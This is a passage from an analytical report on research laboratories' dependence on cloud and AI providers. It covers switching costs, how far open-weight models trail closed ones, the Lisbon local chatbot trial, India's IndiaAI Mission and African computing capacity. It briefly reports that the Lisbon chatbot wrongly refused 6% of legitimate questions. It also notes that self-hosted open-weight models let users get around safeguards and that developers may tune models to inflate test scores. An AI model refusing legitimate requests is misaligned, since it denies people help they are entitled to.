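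National research networks, such as Janet in Britain and the National Knowledge Network in India, run fast lines between universities, and many connect directly to the large cloud companies. On a line of 100 gigabits per second, moving the petabyte would take about 22 hours. A shared dedicated line also cuts the fee by more than half, as the table shows, and universities can split the rent. The saving depends on the network reaching the laboratory at that speed, which is far from certain in countries with few data centres and weak links between cities.

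The largest cost may be paying for two clouds at once, because the laboratory stores its data in both places while it copies and checks its files and moves its programs. Three months of overlap would add about $64,500, which is more than the full fee, and no waiver covers it.

These calculations assume an orderly departure. In the time Anthropic took to shut off Fable 5, a 10-gigabit line could carry about 21 terabytes, or 2% of the petabyte. Sanctions have also cut people off from office services, as in the Nayara case. According to the House of Lords Library, Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, lost access to his Microsoft email in 2025 after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said it never suspended services to the court itself. No comparable case involving a university's research data is widely known, so the probability is hard to judge. A laboratory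 can guard against the risk by keeping a second copy of irreplaceable data on its own machines or with a provider not subject to US orders.

### Whether fees, skills or proprietary services tie users most

For most customers, rebuilding their systems appears to matter more than egress fees. The CMA's *Appendix O* reports on commissioned interviews in which customers named technical problems more often than fees as a reason not to switch. One customer said that fees were not among the top five things it considered. Another said that fees had never exceeded 0.5% of its monthly bill, and that the main burden of switching was time and effort. One customer was paying standard fees while it moved, although its provider appeared to have a free programme for departing customers.

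The CMA warned against reading too much into this. A company that rejects a move because of the engineering work may never calculate the fee, which could still have stopped it if the work had been easy. Some customers may also treat the fees as unavoidable. Microsoft argued from its own records that the fees were negligible for customers, but the CMA's *Appendix P* rejects that inference, partly because the records did not cover how customers made their decisions.

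Customers with large amounts of data were much more concerned. One customer moving from Google to Amazon said the fees influenced which data it took. Another expected to pay ten times as much in fees to run two clouds side by side as to switch completely, because it would have to keep copying data between them. A research-led university complained that it often has to move large amounts of data between clouds, which is slow and expensive and disrupts its other network services.

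Two hypothetical laboratories show why the answers differ. Both store their data on Amazon's cloud at standard prices, and both pay for two months of overlap and $6,000 a month for an engineer to rebuild their systems. The imaging laboratory uses common file formats and open-source programs. The survey laboratory has far less data but built its work on a database and AI tools that only Amazon sells.

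| Cost of moving | Imaging laboratory (1 petabyte) | Survey laboratory (20 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Egress fee at US list price | $53,800 | $1,750 |
| Two months of double storage | $43,000 | $900 |
| Engineer's time | $12,000 (2 months) | $72,000 (12 months) |
| Total | $108,800 | $74,650 |

Free data transfer halves the imaging laboratory's cost of moving but saves the survey laboratory about 2%, so regulators have dealt mainly with the cost that matters most to the imaging laboratory. The survey laboratory still needs a year of an engineer's time, and if nobody on its staff knows another cloud, it must first hire or train someone. Skills and proprietary services are therefore hard to separate as causes of lock-in. The choice of proprietary services is probably the more basic cause, because a laboratory that uses only standard tools needs little knowledge of any one cloud.

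AI may weaken this tie. The CMA expects coding agents to reduce the engineering work of a move at least somewhat. If an agent cut the survey laboratory's rebuilding time from twelve months to three, the laboratory's total cost would fall to about $20,650. But a laboratory that manages patient records would still have to check every permission and repeat its data protection review, and agents save less time on committee approvals.

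The CMA's evidence comes mostly from companies and large public bodies, and only partly applies to laboratories. Scientists often hold more data per dollar of spending than a bank or a shop, so egress fees, before any waivers, should take a larger share of their budgets. But much scientific software is open source and runs on Linux, which makes it easier to move and means that Microsoft's licences affect research computing less than they affect university offices. Small laboratories have fewer engineers than the large customers the CMA questioned, and their grants may pay for storage but not for a migration.

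Many laboratories keep their main data on university machines and send a hosted model only short extracts. Their data does little to tie them to an AI provider, so switching mostly means rewriting prompts and code. Switching is hardest for laboratories that keep large datasets in one cloud and build search indexes, tuned models and agents there. These laboratories can avoid much of the later cost by keeping their original text and training examples in standard formats and recording how they built each index.

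## Open-weight and specialised models as a fallback

A laboratory that keeps its data on its own machines can also run an AI model there. No foreign company or government can switch that model off, so it is an obvious fallback if there is another withdrawal like the one in June 2026. Its value depends on how much weaker it is than the hosted model it replaces and on what it costs to run.

### How far behind open-weight models are

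*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days each major open-weight model trails closed models, counting from the first date on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score, 337, on 1 September. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, level with Claude Fable 5. So by November a laboratory could download a model that scored higher than the one Washington had blocked in June.

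Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day each day although neither model changed. The figure does not show when an open-weight model will match the current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368. It also leaves out models that companies have built but not released.

Other estimates are mostly longer. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general index, compared with three months in its October 2025 estimate. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of these cybersecurity scores come from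 only a few tests. Barry's comparison also predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, so its date may explain part of the difference between three months and six or seven.

### What the lags hide

The measured gap between models can depend heavily on the choice of tests. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about two months behind the best American models, but on CAISI's tests, some of them private, it was about eight months behind. Scores on public tests can be inflated because a developer may tune a model to them or the training data may contain the answers. CAISI is part of a government that would like American models to be ahead, but it fixed its list of tests before it saw any results.

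To combine the tests, CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

On CAISI's ability scale, every 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times higher. DeepSeek should therefore succeed 93% of the time on tasks that GPT-5.5 solves 99.5% of the time, 39% of the time on tasks that GPT-5.5 solves 90% of the time, and 7% of the time on tasks that GPT-5.5 solves half the time. The same gap in ability can therefore make little difference on easy work and a severe difference on hard work.

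The formula gives each model a single level of ability, but the gap also varies by subject. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared an earlier Z.ai model with two American models that were public at the time.

| Test (score in %) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| Olympiad science problems | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
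| Competition mathematics for schools | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private test) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| Building attacks on browser software | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

The small gaps in the first three rows are weak evidence that the fallback performs almost as well, because those rows come from short questions with known answers. In two of them every model is close to full marks, so they cannot separate the best models from the merely good. Long programming jobs resemble research work more closely, and there GLM-5.2 scored little more than half as much as GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's staff found a similar pattern when they gave six models 11 tasks from their own work, including data analysis and experiment design. Mantell and Stewart report that no model met Epoch's standards reliably, and that the open-weight models struggled even on well-defined tasks.

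Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes a market in which closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, while open models make a task very cheap once they can do it. If that is right, falling back on open-weight models would mostly hurt work on hard proofs and long autonomous jobs.

### Portuguese public services on a local model

An experiment in Portugal shows how well a modest local model can do on a narrow task. Since January 2025 the government's website has offered a chatbot, supplied by a large technology company, that answers questions about some 2,300 public services. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (Branco, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that researchers at the University of Lisbon built on machines they controlled. Their program searches the website for pages relevant to each question and passes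 up to three of them to the model along with the question. The main model, Gervásio 70B, is a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 with extra training on Portuguese text.

The researchers wrote 146 questions with reference answers, and a wordier version of each. A separate AI model scored every reply from 0 to 5 for how closely its meaning matched the reference answer.

| System | Short questions | Wordier questions |
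|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B with website search | 4.14 | 3.97 |
| Commercial chatbot | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| Gervásio 70B alone | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 3.29 | 3.45 |
| Gervásio 8B (8 billion parameters) with website search | 2.84 | 2.70 |

The local system roughly matched the commercial one. Searching the website improved the answers more than the Portuguese training did, though the smallest model still performed poorly. The local system refused 98% of 61 improper requests, while the commercial chatbot refused all of them. Its main fault was that it was too cautious, rejecting 6% of legitimate questions as outside its subject.

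Gervásio 70B is based on Llama 3.3 70B, which was also the judge and may have favoured answers phrased like its own. The test also rewards finding the right page, which is a small part of what scientists use AI for.

The paper's title refers to affordability, but the paper gives no costs. A compressed copy of the 70-billion-parameter model needs about 48 gigabytes of memory, and the team tested heavy use on ten Nvidia L40 chips. At an assumed $8,000 each, the chips would cost $80,000, excluding the server, electricity and staff. With 500 people using the system at once, the typical wait for 100 tokens, or about 75 words, was 60 seconds. That would be tolerable for a university help desk, but a programming agent writing 10,000 tokens at that speed would take 100 minutes.

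### Hardware for a 2.8-trillion-parameter model

The strongest open-weight models need far more. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), which is 40 times as many as Gervásio 70B. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, gives 3 trillion for its successor, probably a rounded figure, since Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further. If each parameter takes four bits, or half a byte, the weights of K3 occupy

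2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1,400 gigabytes.

Nvidia's H200, one of the chips CAISI uses to run open-weight models, has 141 gigabytes of memory. K3's weights take up 1,400 gigabytes, so they nearly fill ten of these chips, leaving 10 gigabytes free. The model also needs memory for the text of every conversation in progress, so ten chips are too few in practice. K3 uses only some of its parameters for each token, which reduces the computation, but all of them must be in the chips' memory for it to answer quickly.

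| Model and precision | Weights (gigabytes) | Fewest H200 chips | Servers of eight chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Ergo (1.1 trillion parameters), 4 bits | 550 | 4 | 1 |
| Kimi K3, 4 bits | 1,400 | 10 | 2 |
| Kimi K3, 8 bits | 2,800 | 20 | 3 |

Storing a model's parameters in fewer bits can make its answers worse. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at eight bits, the precision Z.ai seems to use, and checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's published scores. A laboratory that ran the model at four bits would need to make the same check.

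Suppose each chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server. Two servers then cost $640,000, and together they can serve 200 people at once. If 1,000 of a country's 50,000 researchers send requests at the same moment, the country needs five such pairs, which cost $3.2 million, or $800,000 a year over four years, before electricity and staff. The earlier example justified spending at most $570,000 a year on a fallback that prevents 60% of the loss from a withdrawal. On these assumptions, buying the machines and leaving them idle until an emergency is not worth the cost.

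Buying machines for a fallback is easier to justify if they are used every day. Universities could send repetitive jobs, such as sorting abstracts, to their own model and pay for a hosted one only when the task is hard. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain the most ground in repetitive automation. Renting chips from a cloud company would avoid the purchase, but the fallback would then depend on a company that can end the service.

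Setting up the software around the model may be harder than buying the hardware. Antoine Bosselut warned that most scientists lack the time to do this for agents, but small details matter even for simple questions. When CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10%. Newer models may narrow the gap. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, against 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. One national team could also build the tools once and share them with laboratories.

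### Specialised scientific models

Many scientific tools avoid the hardware problem because they are small. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind published in 2021, has about 93 million parameters, while Kimi K3 has 30,000 times as many.

A general model has to learn grammar, programming languages and many facts, because its developer cannot know what users will ask. AlphaFold has a single task, which is to predict the positions of a protein's atoms from its sequence and related sequences. Its designers built in some knowledge of molecular geometry, so it had less to learn from examples. The computation needed for training rises with the size of the model and the amount of data, and both are small for AlphaFold. DeepMind described its training hardware as roughly equivalent to 100 to 200 graphics chips running for a few weeks. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to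 train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative. A supercomputer that sustained 10¹⁸ operations a second would need 67 days to train Kimi K2.5 and about two years to train GPT-5.

For specialised models, good data are usually scarcer than computing power. AlphaFold was trained on roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over five decades and placed in a public database. Weather prediction and astronomy have similarly large and orderly records. Materials science does not, and Science|Business reports that start-ups hope to fill the gap with automated testing laboratories. Özcan, who calls data "the central constraint for AI for science" in an Arq Foundation report, argues that a weaker physics model trained on data from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, would be worth more than the best model trained without those data.

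Recent history supports the argument in fields where the data are public. When DeepMind launched AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, scientists could use it only through a website that limited their daily requests. By November, researchers at MIT had released Boltz-1, an open model of about the same accuracy, though no university has replaced a leading general model in six months.

But AlphaFold cannot correct a script or summarise a paper, and scientists use hosted models for much work of that kind. The data argument therefore supports building specialised models but gives little reason to think they can replace hosted ones. It also suggests that losing access to the newer "AI scientist" systems would do less harm than their publicity implies. According to Özcan's report, these systems still fail systematically on some scientific tasks, partly because scientists rarely record the everyday process of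 discovery from which a model could learn.

### Reliance on Chinese releases

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so a research system that falls back on them exchanges one foreign source for another. Moonshot can still switch off its hosted service, which was the only way to use its K3.1 Pro model for the first 12 days after launch. Willison (2026) noted at the launch, in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that the company had promised the weights but not yet released them.

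Woodward and Rogoyski judge open-weight models to be a more capable but more politically exposed hedge than people commonly assume. A ministry's own security service could forbid Chinese models on university machines, or partners abroad could refuse to share data with a laboratory that runs one. Choosing Ergo instead would avoid these objections but add about three more months of lag.

Future releases could also stop. Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind the leading closed model when Meta published its weights in 2024, but Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through an API. It also lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as API-only, although Alibaba had published the weights of earlier Qwen models. Companies publish weights when it suits their business, and they could stop without any intervention from Beijing or Washington.

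American companies accuse Chinese developers of distilling their models. If the accusation is right, tighter American controls would weaken the open-weight fallback as well as access to hosted models. After Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation, Chinese developers went two months without a major release, which seemed to support the accusation. 佘 points to K3.1 Pro as a counterexample, and Moonshot credits new designs for K3's progress. K3.1 Pro is only a partly convincing counterexample, because it builds on K3, which Moonshot had trained before those two months began.

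### What a downloaded copy secures

A research system can download and store a model's weights cheaply, even if it cannot yet afford to run them. Kimi K3's 1,400 gigabytes take a little over three hours to download at one gigabit per second and fit on a few ordinary disks. If a ministry waits for a crisis, the developer may have taken the files down or a new rule may forbid the transfer.

If a laboratory downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own hardware, its copy stays the same and its data need never leave the building. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes open-weight models as "a dependable base that providers can’t change or deprecate".

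The downloaded copy does not include later improvements, so it falls further behind the best hosted models with every new release. It has no information from papers published after its training unless the laboratory connects it to a search tool, as the Lisbon team did. It still needs imported chips, so a country that cannot buy replacements will eventually lose the ability to run it. The download also includes any hidden flaws in the model, which is one reason outside safety tests matter.

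An institution that runs a model on its own machines also takes over duties that a provider used to perform. CAISI notes that users who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, and no company monitors for misuse. A university that offers such a model to thousands of students would have to keep its own logs, control who has access and decide which requests in biology or computer security to refuse.

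## India's publicly funded models and computing

A research system needs chips and skilled engineers to run an open-weight model. India's government has been paying for both since March 2024, when the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme that subsidises computing, models, data and training. Its budget is 10,372 crore (103.72 billion) rupees, or about $1.15 billion at an assumed 90 rupees to the dollar.

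### Cheap chips with few takers

Private companies own most of the programme's GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Data-centre operators such as Yotta and Tata Communications buy them and bid an hourly price, and the electronics and IT ministry pays part of the bill for users it approves. IANS (2026) reports that the pool had 38,231 GPUs in March 2026, each costing users about 65 rupees (72 US cents) an hour. The average winning bid in the first three rounds was about 115 rupees, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The 40% discount mentioned in webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026) would reduce that to about 69 rupees, close to the price users pay.

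Startups, universities, students and government bodies can all apply. By March the ministry had approved 190 projects.

| Type of user | Approved projects |
|---|---|
| Government bodies | 78 |
| Startups and small businesses | 46 |
| Early-stage startups | 30 |
| Universities and researchers | 27 |
| Students | 5 |
| Early-stage researchers | 4 |

The last three rows add up to 36 projects, or 19% of the total. Some of the government projects may come from public laboratories, so the research system's true share could be higher.

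By August the count had risen to 237 projects with 9.3 million approved GPU-hours, according to a reply to parliament reported in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Running all 38,231 chips day and night for a year would supply 335 million hours. The approved hours are 2.8% of that, or about 1,060 chips in constant use. If research projects received a fifth of the approved hours, which is only a guess based on their share of projects, the whole research system had the equivalent of about 200 chips in constant use.

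The 9.3 million hours cannot include the large allocations to companies that train models, because the startup Sarvam AI alone received 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months, or about 18 million hours. Adding those hours raises the share to about 8%, and including other model builders would raise it further. Even so, a senior official told Business Standard in October that India did not have enough demand for GPUs, and that the ministry would encourage the operators to sell spare capacity abroad.

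The ministry is nevertheless adding 10,000 chips, and this time it will buy five years of their use in advance and hand out the hours to applicants. At the earlier average of 115 rupees an hour, the 438 million hours would cost about 5,000 crore rupees, nearly half of the mission's budget. Buying in advance guarantees the operators a customer and shifts the risk of idle chips to the government.

Low demand from scientists is not very surprising, because the mission subsidises what a laboratory needs to train or run a model, while most researchers want a finished service. A biologist who wants help with a script has no use for a bare GPU. Groups that do need large machines may already have access to one of the 40 supercomputers that the separate National Supercomputing Mission has installed, according to *India Expands Supercomputing to Boost AI, Weather, and Scientific Research* (Mehta, 2026).

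Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, objects that computing takes more than 40% of the budget, although its price falls every year without any help from India and the chips will be outdated within a few years. Sahdev would rather pay for text and speech in Indian languages, which no foreign company has much reason to collect. The low uptake and the decision to buy five years of chip time in advance both support this view. But Indian teams could hardly have trained large models without the subsidised chips.

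### How the state chose its model builders

The mission received more than 500 proposals to build models, according to PIB, the government's press office, and chose 12 in two phases. By August 2026 it had chosen 20, 12 of them for large models that handle more than text and eight for small language models. Most of the builders are companies. BharatGen, a consortium of public institutes led by IIT Bombay, is the main exception.

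The support comes largely as computing. Sarvam's subsidy was worth about 99 crore rupees, or $11 million. Rediff's *Sarvam AI Co-Founder Counters Social Media Scrutiny On Token Factory* (2026) reports that the company said the money went to the cloud operators that supplied the chips. BharatGen's award was 988.6 crore rupees, about ten times as much.

The developers keep the intellectual property in their models. The state planned to take a 1–2% stake in Sarvam in return for the subsidised computing, using instruments that convert into shares, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission Support*. At the company's valuation of $1.5 billion, the stake would be worth $15–30 million, so the government could recover more than its $11 million subsidy. But a stake of that size would not give it control of the company. The publicly reported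 terms also do not guarantee universities a price or a right to updated versions, both of which a ministry worried about dependence might have requested.

### What Sarvam built

Sarvam's progress since 2025 is the programme's best result. Its earlier model, Sarvam M, had 23.6 billion parameters and built on Mistral Small, an open-weight model from France. In February 2026 the company launched two models that it had trained from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Sarvam AI says in *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* that it did all the training in India on the mission's chips and prepared the training data itself.

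Both models are mixtures of experts, so they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, about 10 billion in the larger model and 2.4 billion in the smaller. Business Today's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (2026) reports that the smaller model was trained on 16 trillion tokens. The data included code, mathematics, web pages and text in ten widely spoken Indian languages. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on another team's small Tamil model, adds that Sarvam's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, covers all 22 languages listed in India's constitution. A tokenizer that handles Tamil badly splits Tamil words into many more tokens than English words, which makes Tamil requests slower and more expensive.

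Sarvam published the weights under the Apache licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell them. An ordinary department could also run the larger model, because its weights take up about 106 gigabytes at eight bits per parameter and fit on a single H200 chip. Kimi K3 needs at least twenty of these chips at the same precision.

### BharatGen, a model run by universities

The BharatGen consortium began in 2024 with money from the science ministry and includes several Indian Institutes of Technology. Its first language model, Param-1, has 2.9 billion parameters. The team trained it from scratch on English and Hindi. Hindi made up a quarter of the text, a far larger share than foreign developers normally use. Param-2, launched in February 2026, is a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion parameters that covers 22 Indian languages. The consortium has also made models that recognise speech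 and read scanned documents, and it aims eventually to build a model with a trillion parameters.

The Param models' weights are open to download, but Param-1's licence allows only non-commercial use. This suits universities but rules out companies that might otherwise maintain the model or build services on it.

Of India's projects, BharatGen comes closest to the common ownership that economists recommend to prevent hold-up, because publicly funded institutes run the model and their students learn how to train the next one. The model's weakness is its small size, at 17 billion parameters. It can sort documents or answer simple questions in Marathi, but a chemist who wants help planning a synthesis will still use a hosted model.

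### Test results in English and Indian languages

According to Sarvam AI's model card, its 105-billion-parameter model matches or beats several major closed models. In April, the independent tester Artificial Analysis scored it at 18 on its index of general ability (*Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B*, 2026), when the best models scored above 50. Sarvam's smaller model scored 12 and the older Sarvam M scored 8. The company had more than doubled its score while no longer building on a French model.

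That index mostly measures science, reasoning and programming in English. Indian languages should be Sarvam's strength, but results there are hard to compare. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that Indian developers have no standard test, and that Sarvam reports results on MILU, a well-known test, for its smaller model but not its larger one. One of the few tests to cover both Sarvam's 30-billion-parameter model and Param-2 has authors from BharatGen. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) may provide a better basis for comparison, since it publishes a set of tests that runs the same questions on Sarvam's models and on open-weight models from Nvidia, Google and Alibaba.

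*IndicDBBench* (2026) tested how well models turn plain-language questions into correct database queries, a skill many laboratories need. Sarvam's larger model answered 20% of the questions correctly in English, 15% in Hindi and 11% in Marathi. Although it was trained on Indian text, its accuracy fell by 7.0 percentage points from English to the average of five Indian languages, more than a third of its English score. The drop was 6.5 and 6.1 points for two small OpenAI models and 18.6 for Google's open-weight Gemma 3.

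The pattern is similar for following precise instructions, such as a word limit. *IndicIFEval* (2026) tested this in 14 Indian languages and found that the best open-weight models scored more than ten points below the closed ones. From English to Hindi, the open-weight models' scores dropped nearly as little as the closed models' did, but their drop in Odia and Sanskrit was about six times as large as in Hindi.

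Indian developers do best in speech. *SraVaani 1.0* (2026) compared speech-to-text systems, including Sarvam's, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and IndicConformer from AI4Bharat, a laboratory at IIT Madras. The table shows the percentage of words each system got wrong in six of the languages tested.

| Language | Sarvam | Gemini 3 Flash | IndicConformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 14.5 | 14.5 | 13.8 |
| Bengali | 25.0 | 24.7 | 22.7 |
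| Gujarati | 19.5 | 19.1 | 19.0 |
| Kannada | 31.2 | 32.9 | 28.4 |
| Assamese | 19.1 | 23.2 | 18.5 |
| Konkani | 57.3 | 80.9 | 53.5 |

The university's model made the fewest errors of the three in all six languages. The Konkani figures come from only 11 minutes of audio, and Gemini 3 Flash is a cheap general model, so Google's strongest system might do better. Even so, linguists and public health teams that record interviews in Assamese have a good Indian system to use, and losing access to Gemini would affect them very little.

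### Who uses the Indian models

There is little evidence of use in universities. The August reply to parliament gave figures for chips, projects and GPU-hours, but not for researchers. It also listed 20 AI tools from the mission's competitions that were in use at public institutions. PIB reports that AIKosh, the mission's platform for sharing datasets and models, had 11,000 registered users and 26,000 downloads by December 2025. Two months later it offered 7,541 datasets and 273 models, so the typical item had probably been downloaded only a few times.

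Commercial use is easier to find. Sarvam runs its smaller model in Samvaad, its product for automated customer conversations. In November 2026 it opened Token Factory, which sells access to Sarvam's own models and to foreign open-weight ones, running on chips in India. The company's largest published traffic figure is for a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with which it was already processing more than 450 billion tokens a day, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026). Co-founder Pratyush Kumar says that India uses a few trillion tokens a day and imports most of them. If "a few" means three, Sarvam's DeepSeek traffic is equivalent to 15% of the national total.

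American chatbots have a far larger audience. OpenAI said in February 2026 that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in India. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reports a talk by Sarvam's other founder, Vivek Raghavan, who objected that Indians are sending their data abroad and buying back the intelligence, as colonial India once exported cotton and imported cloth. Raghavan has an obvious interest in the argument, and gave the talk on the day Sarvam opened Token Factory.

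### Free subscriptions and foreign hardware

Foreign companies have offered their paid AI services free in India for limited periods. In July 2025 the telephone company Airtel began offering its 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity's paid search assistant, and Google gave college students a free year of its premium Gemini plan. Google then offered customers of Jio, a rival network, the plan free for 18 months. From 4 November 2025 OpenAI gave anyone in India who signed up a free year of ChatGPT Go, which had cost 399 rupees a month.

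These offers closely resemble the early discounts in the switching-cost model. The first free years have begun to expire. If the model is right, many students will start paying even though free rivals are just as good. If many leave instead, lock-in among individual users must be weak.

OpenAI has also gone directly to universities. In 2025 it promised about half a million free ChatGPT licences to Indian teachers and students. In February 2026 it announced agreements with six institutions, including IIT Delhi and the medical institute AIIMS in New Delhi, to reach more than 100,000 students and staff. The mission's 36 approved research projects are a different kind of help, but the numbers suggest that a young Indian scientist is more likely to encounter ChatGPT before a system supported by the mission.

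Some of the Indian business groups that supply the mission also work with American AI companies. Google owns part of Jio, which supplies chips to the mission and distributes Gemini. The Tata group, whose communications company also supplies the mission, agreed in February 2026 to provide OpenAI with data-centre capacity. Google plans to spend $15 billion over five years on a data-centre hub in Visakhapatnam, about 13 times the mission's entire budget. A dispute between the Indian government and an American company would therefore also put pressure on Indian firms, which would probably lobby for a quick settlement.

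The mission's own chips also come from American companies, which Business Standard lists as Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google. The short-lived US export rule of January 2025 would have limited India to roughly 50,000 advanced chips over two years unless it obtained special licences. That is not many more than the mission already has. India is investing 1.64 trillion rupees in 12 semiconductor projects, almost 16 times the mission's budget. But the Tata plant in Gujarat will make chips with features of 28 to 110 nanometres, suited to cars and appliances, while Nvidia's H100 needs a 4-nanometre process.

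In February 2026 the Abu Dhabi company G42 and the American chipmaker Cerebras announced that they would install a supercomputer in India with a speed of eight exaflops, or eight billion billion operations a second. On the manufacturers' own figures, that is about equal to 8,000 Nvidia H100 chips. India's state computing centre, C-DAC, is a partner, and the companies promised that data would stay in India under Indian rules. The machine would give researchers much more computing without using the mission's budget. However, Cerebras is based in California, and G42 needs American licences for its own advanced chips. A US order could therefore cut off spare parts and software updates even if Gulf money paid for the machine. Laboratories would also depend on one more supplier, and would have to adapt some of their programs because Cerebras chips work differently from Nvidia's.

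### Whether India has gained control

One sign that the programme has built real capacity is that at least two Indian teams have now trained their own models from scratch, whereas a few years ago Indian teams mostly adapted foreign ones. Sarvam can also run very large models for paying customers, which is a separate skill. Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) lists Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, among those on Token Factory. Developers reach it through the same kind of interface as OpenAI's models, so a laboratory that loses an American service could switch by changing a web address and a model name and then checking the results. Kumar says that Sarvam bought the chips for this service privately, which suggests that a commercial market is growing beside the subsidised one.

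Critics saw Sarvam's sale of Chinese models as a retreat, and many Indians complained online that the company had been chosen to reduce reliance on foreign technology. S. Krishnan, the ministry's top official, answered that AI companies need revenue and that Sarvam had not misused public support. He said government departments also use open-weight models because "the data does not leak out of the country". In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan blame government policy, which they say has picked a few favoured companies without building the wider industry that would let them earn enough from Indian models to survive.

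The stronger objection concerns updates. Sarvam operates Kimi but cannot improve it as Moonshot can, and its own models are too weak to replace it for hard scientific work. More chips will probably not solve this. An H100 that sustains 40% of its rated speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so by Epoch AI's estimate the final training run of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 would need

5.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 4 million GPU-hours.

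Sarvam's allocation was more than four times that. The comparison is rough because it leaves out Moonshot's failed experiments and the earlier models it built on, and because Sarvam had to divide its hours between two models. Still, the mission already has enough hardware to train a far better model than India has produced. It probably lacks data and experienced researchers, which supports Sahdev's complaint about the budget.

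The programme's protection depends on what is withdrawn. If the US government blocked American hosted models again, Indian laboratories could switch to running Kimi on machines in India and lose a few months of progress, and their speech tools would keep working. A halt to chip sales or to new Chinese models would do harm more slowly, but only a much better Indian model could make up for the loss of the Chinese ones.

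The government seems to know that its own models are not yet enough. In late June 2026, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, Krishnan attended a US-led summit on technology supply chains in Washington and asked how India could rely on American AI. *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026) quotes him saying "we can't have abrupt cutoffs" and reports the answer that "trusted partners" would have no trouble with access. Krishnan mentioned no written commitment. Such a promise would not cover a company that withdraws its service for its own reasons, as Microsoft did with Nayara Energy.

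## African language models and access to computing

Most African researchers have no pool of subsidised chips to apply to, whereas India's government offers more than its researchers have asked for. A scientist in Dakar or Kampala is more likely to use a strong model through a foreign company's website than on a computer in their own country.

### Data centres and supercomputers

Boyd Chislett told a conference in Cape Town in November that Africa has a fifth of the world's people but less than 1% of its data-centre facilities (Tredger 2026, *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions*). Chislett is a senior manager at Cassava Technologies, an African company that builds data centres, so the comparison helps to sell its services. Bloomberg gives a similar figure for AI data centres (Popa 2026, *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI*). Cassava's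 centre in Cape Town has 2,000 GPUs, about a twentieth of the number in India's pool.

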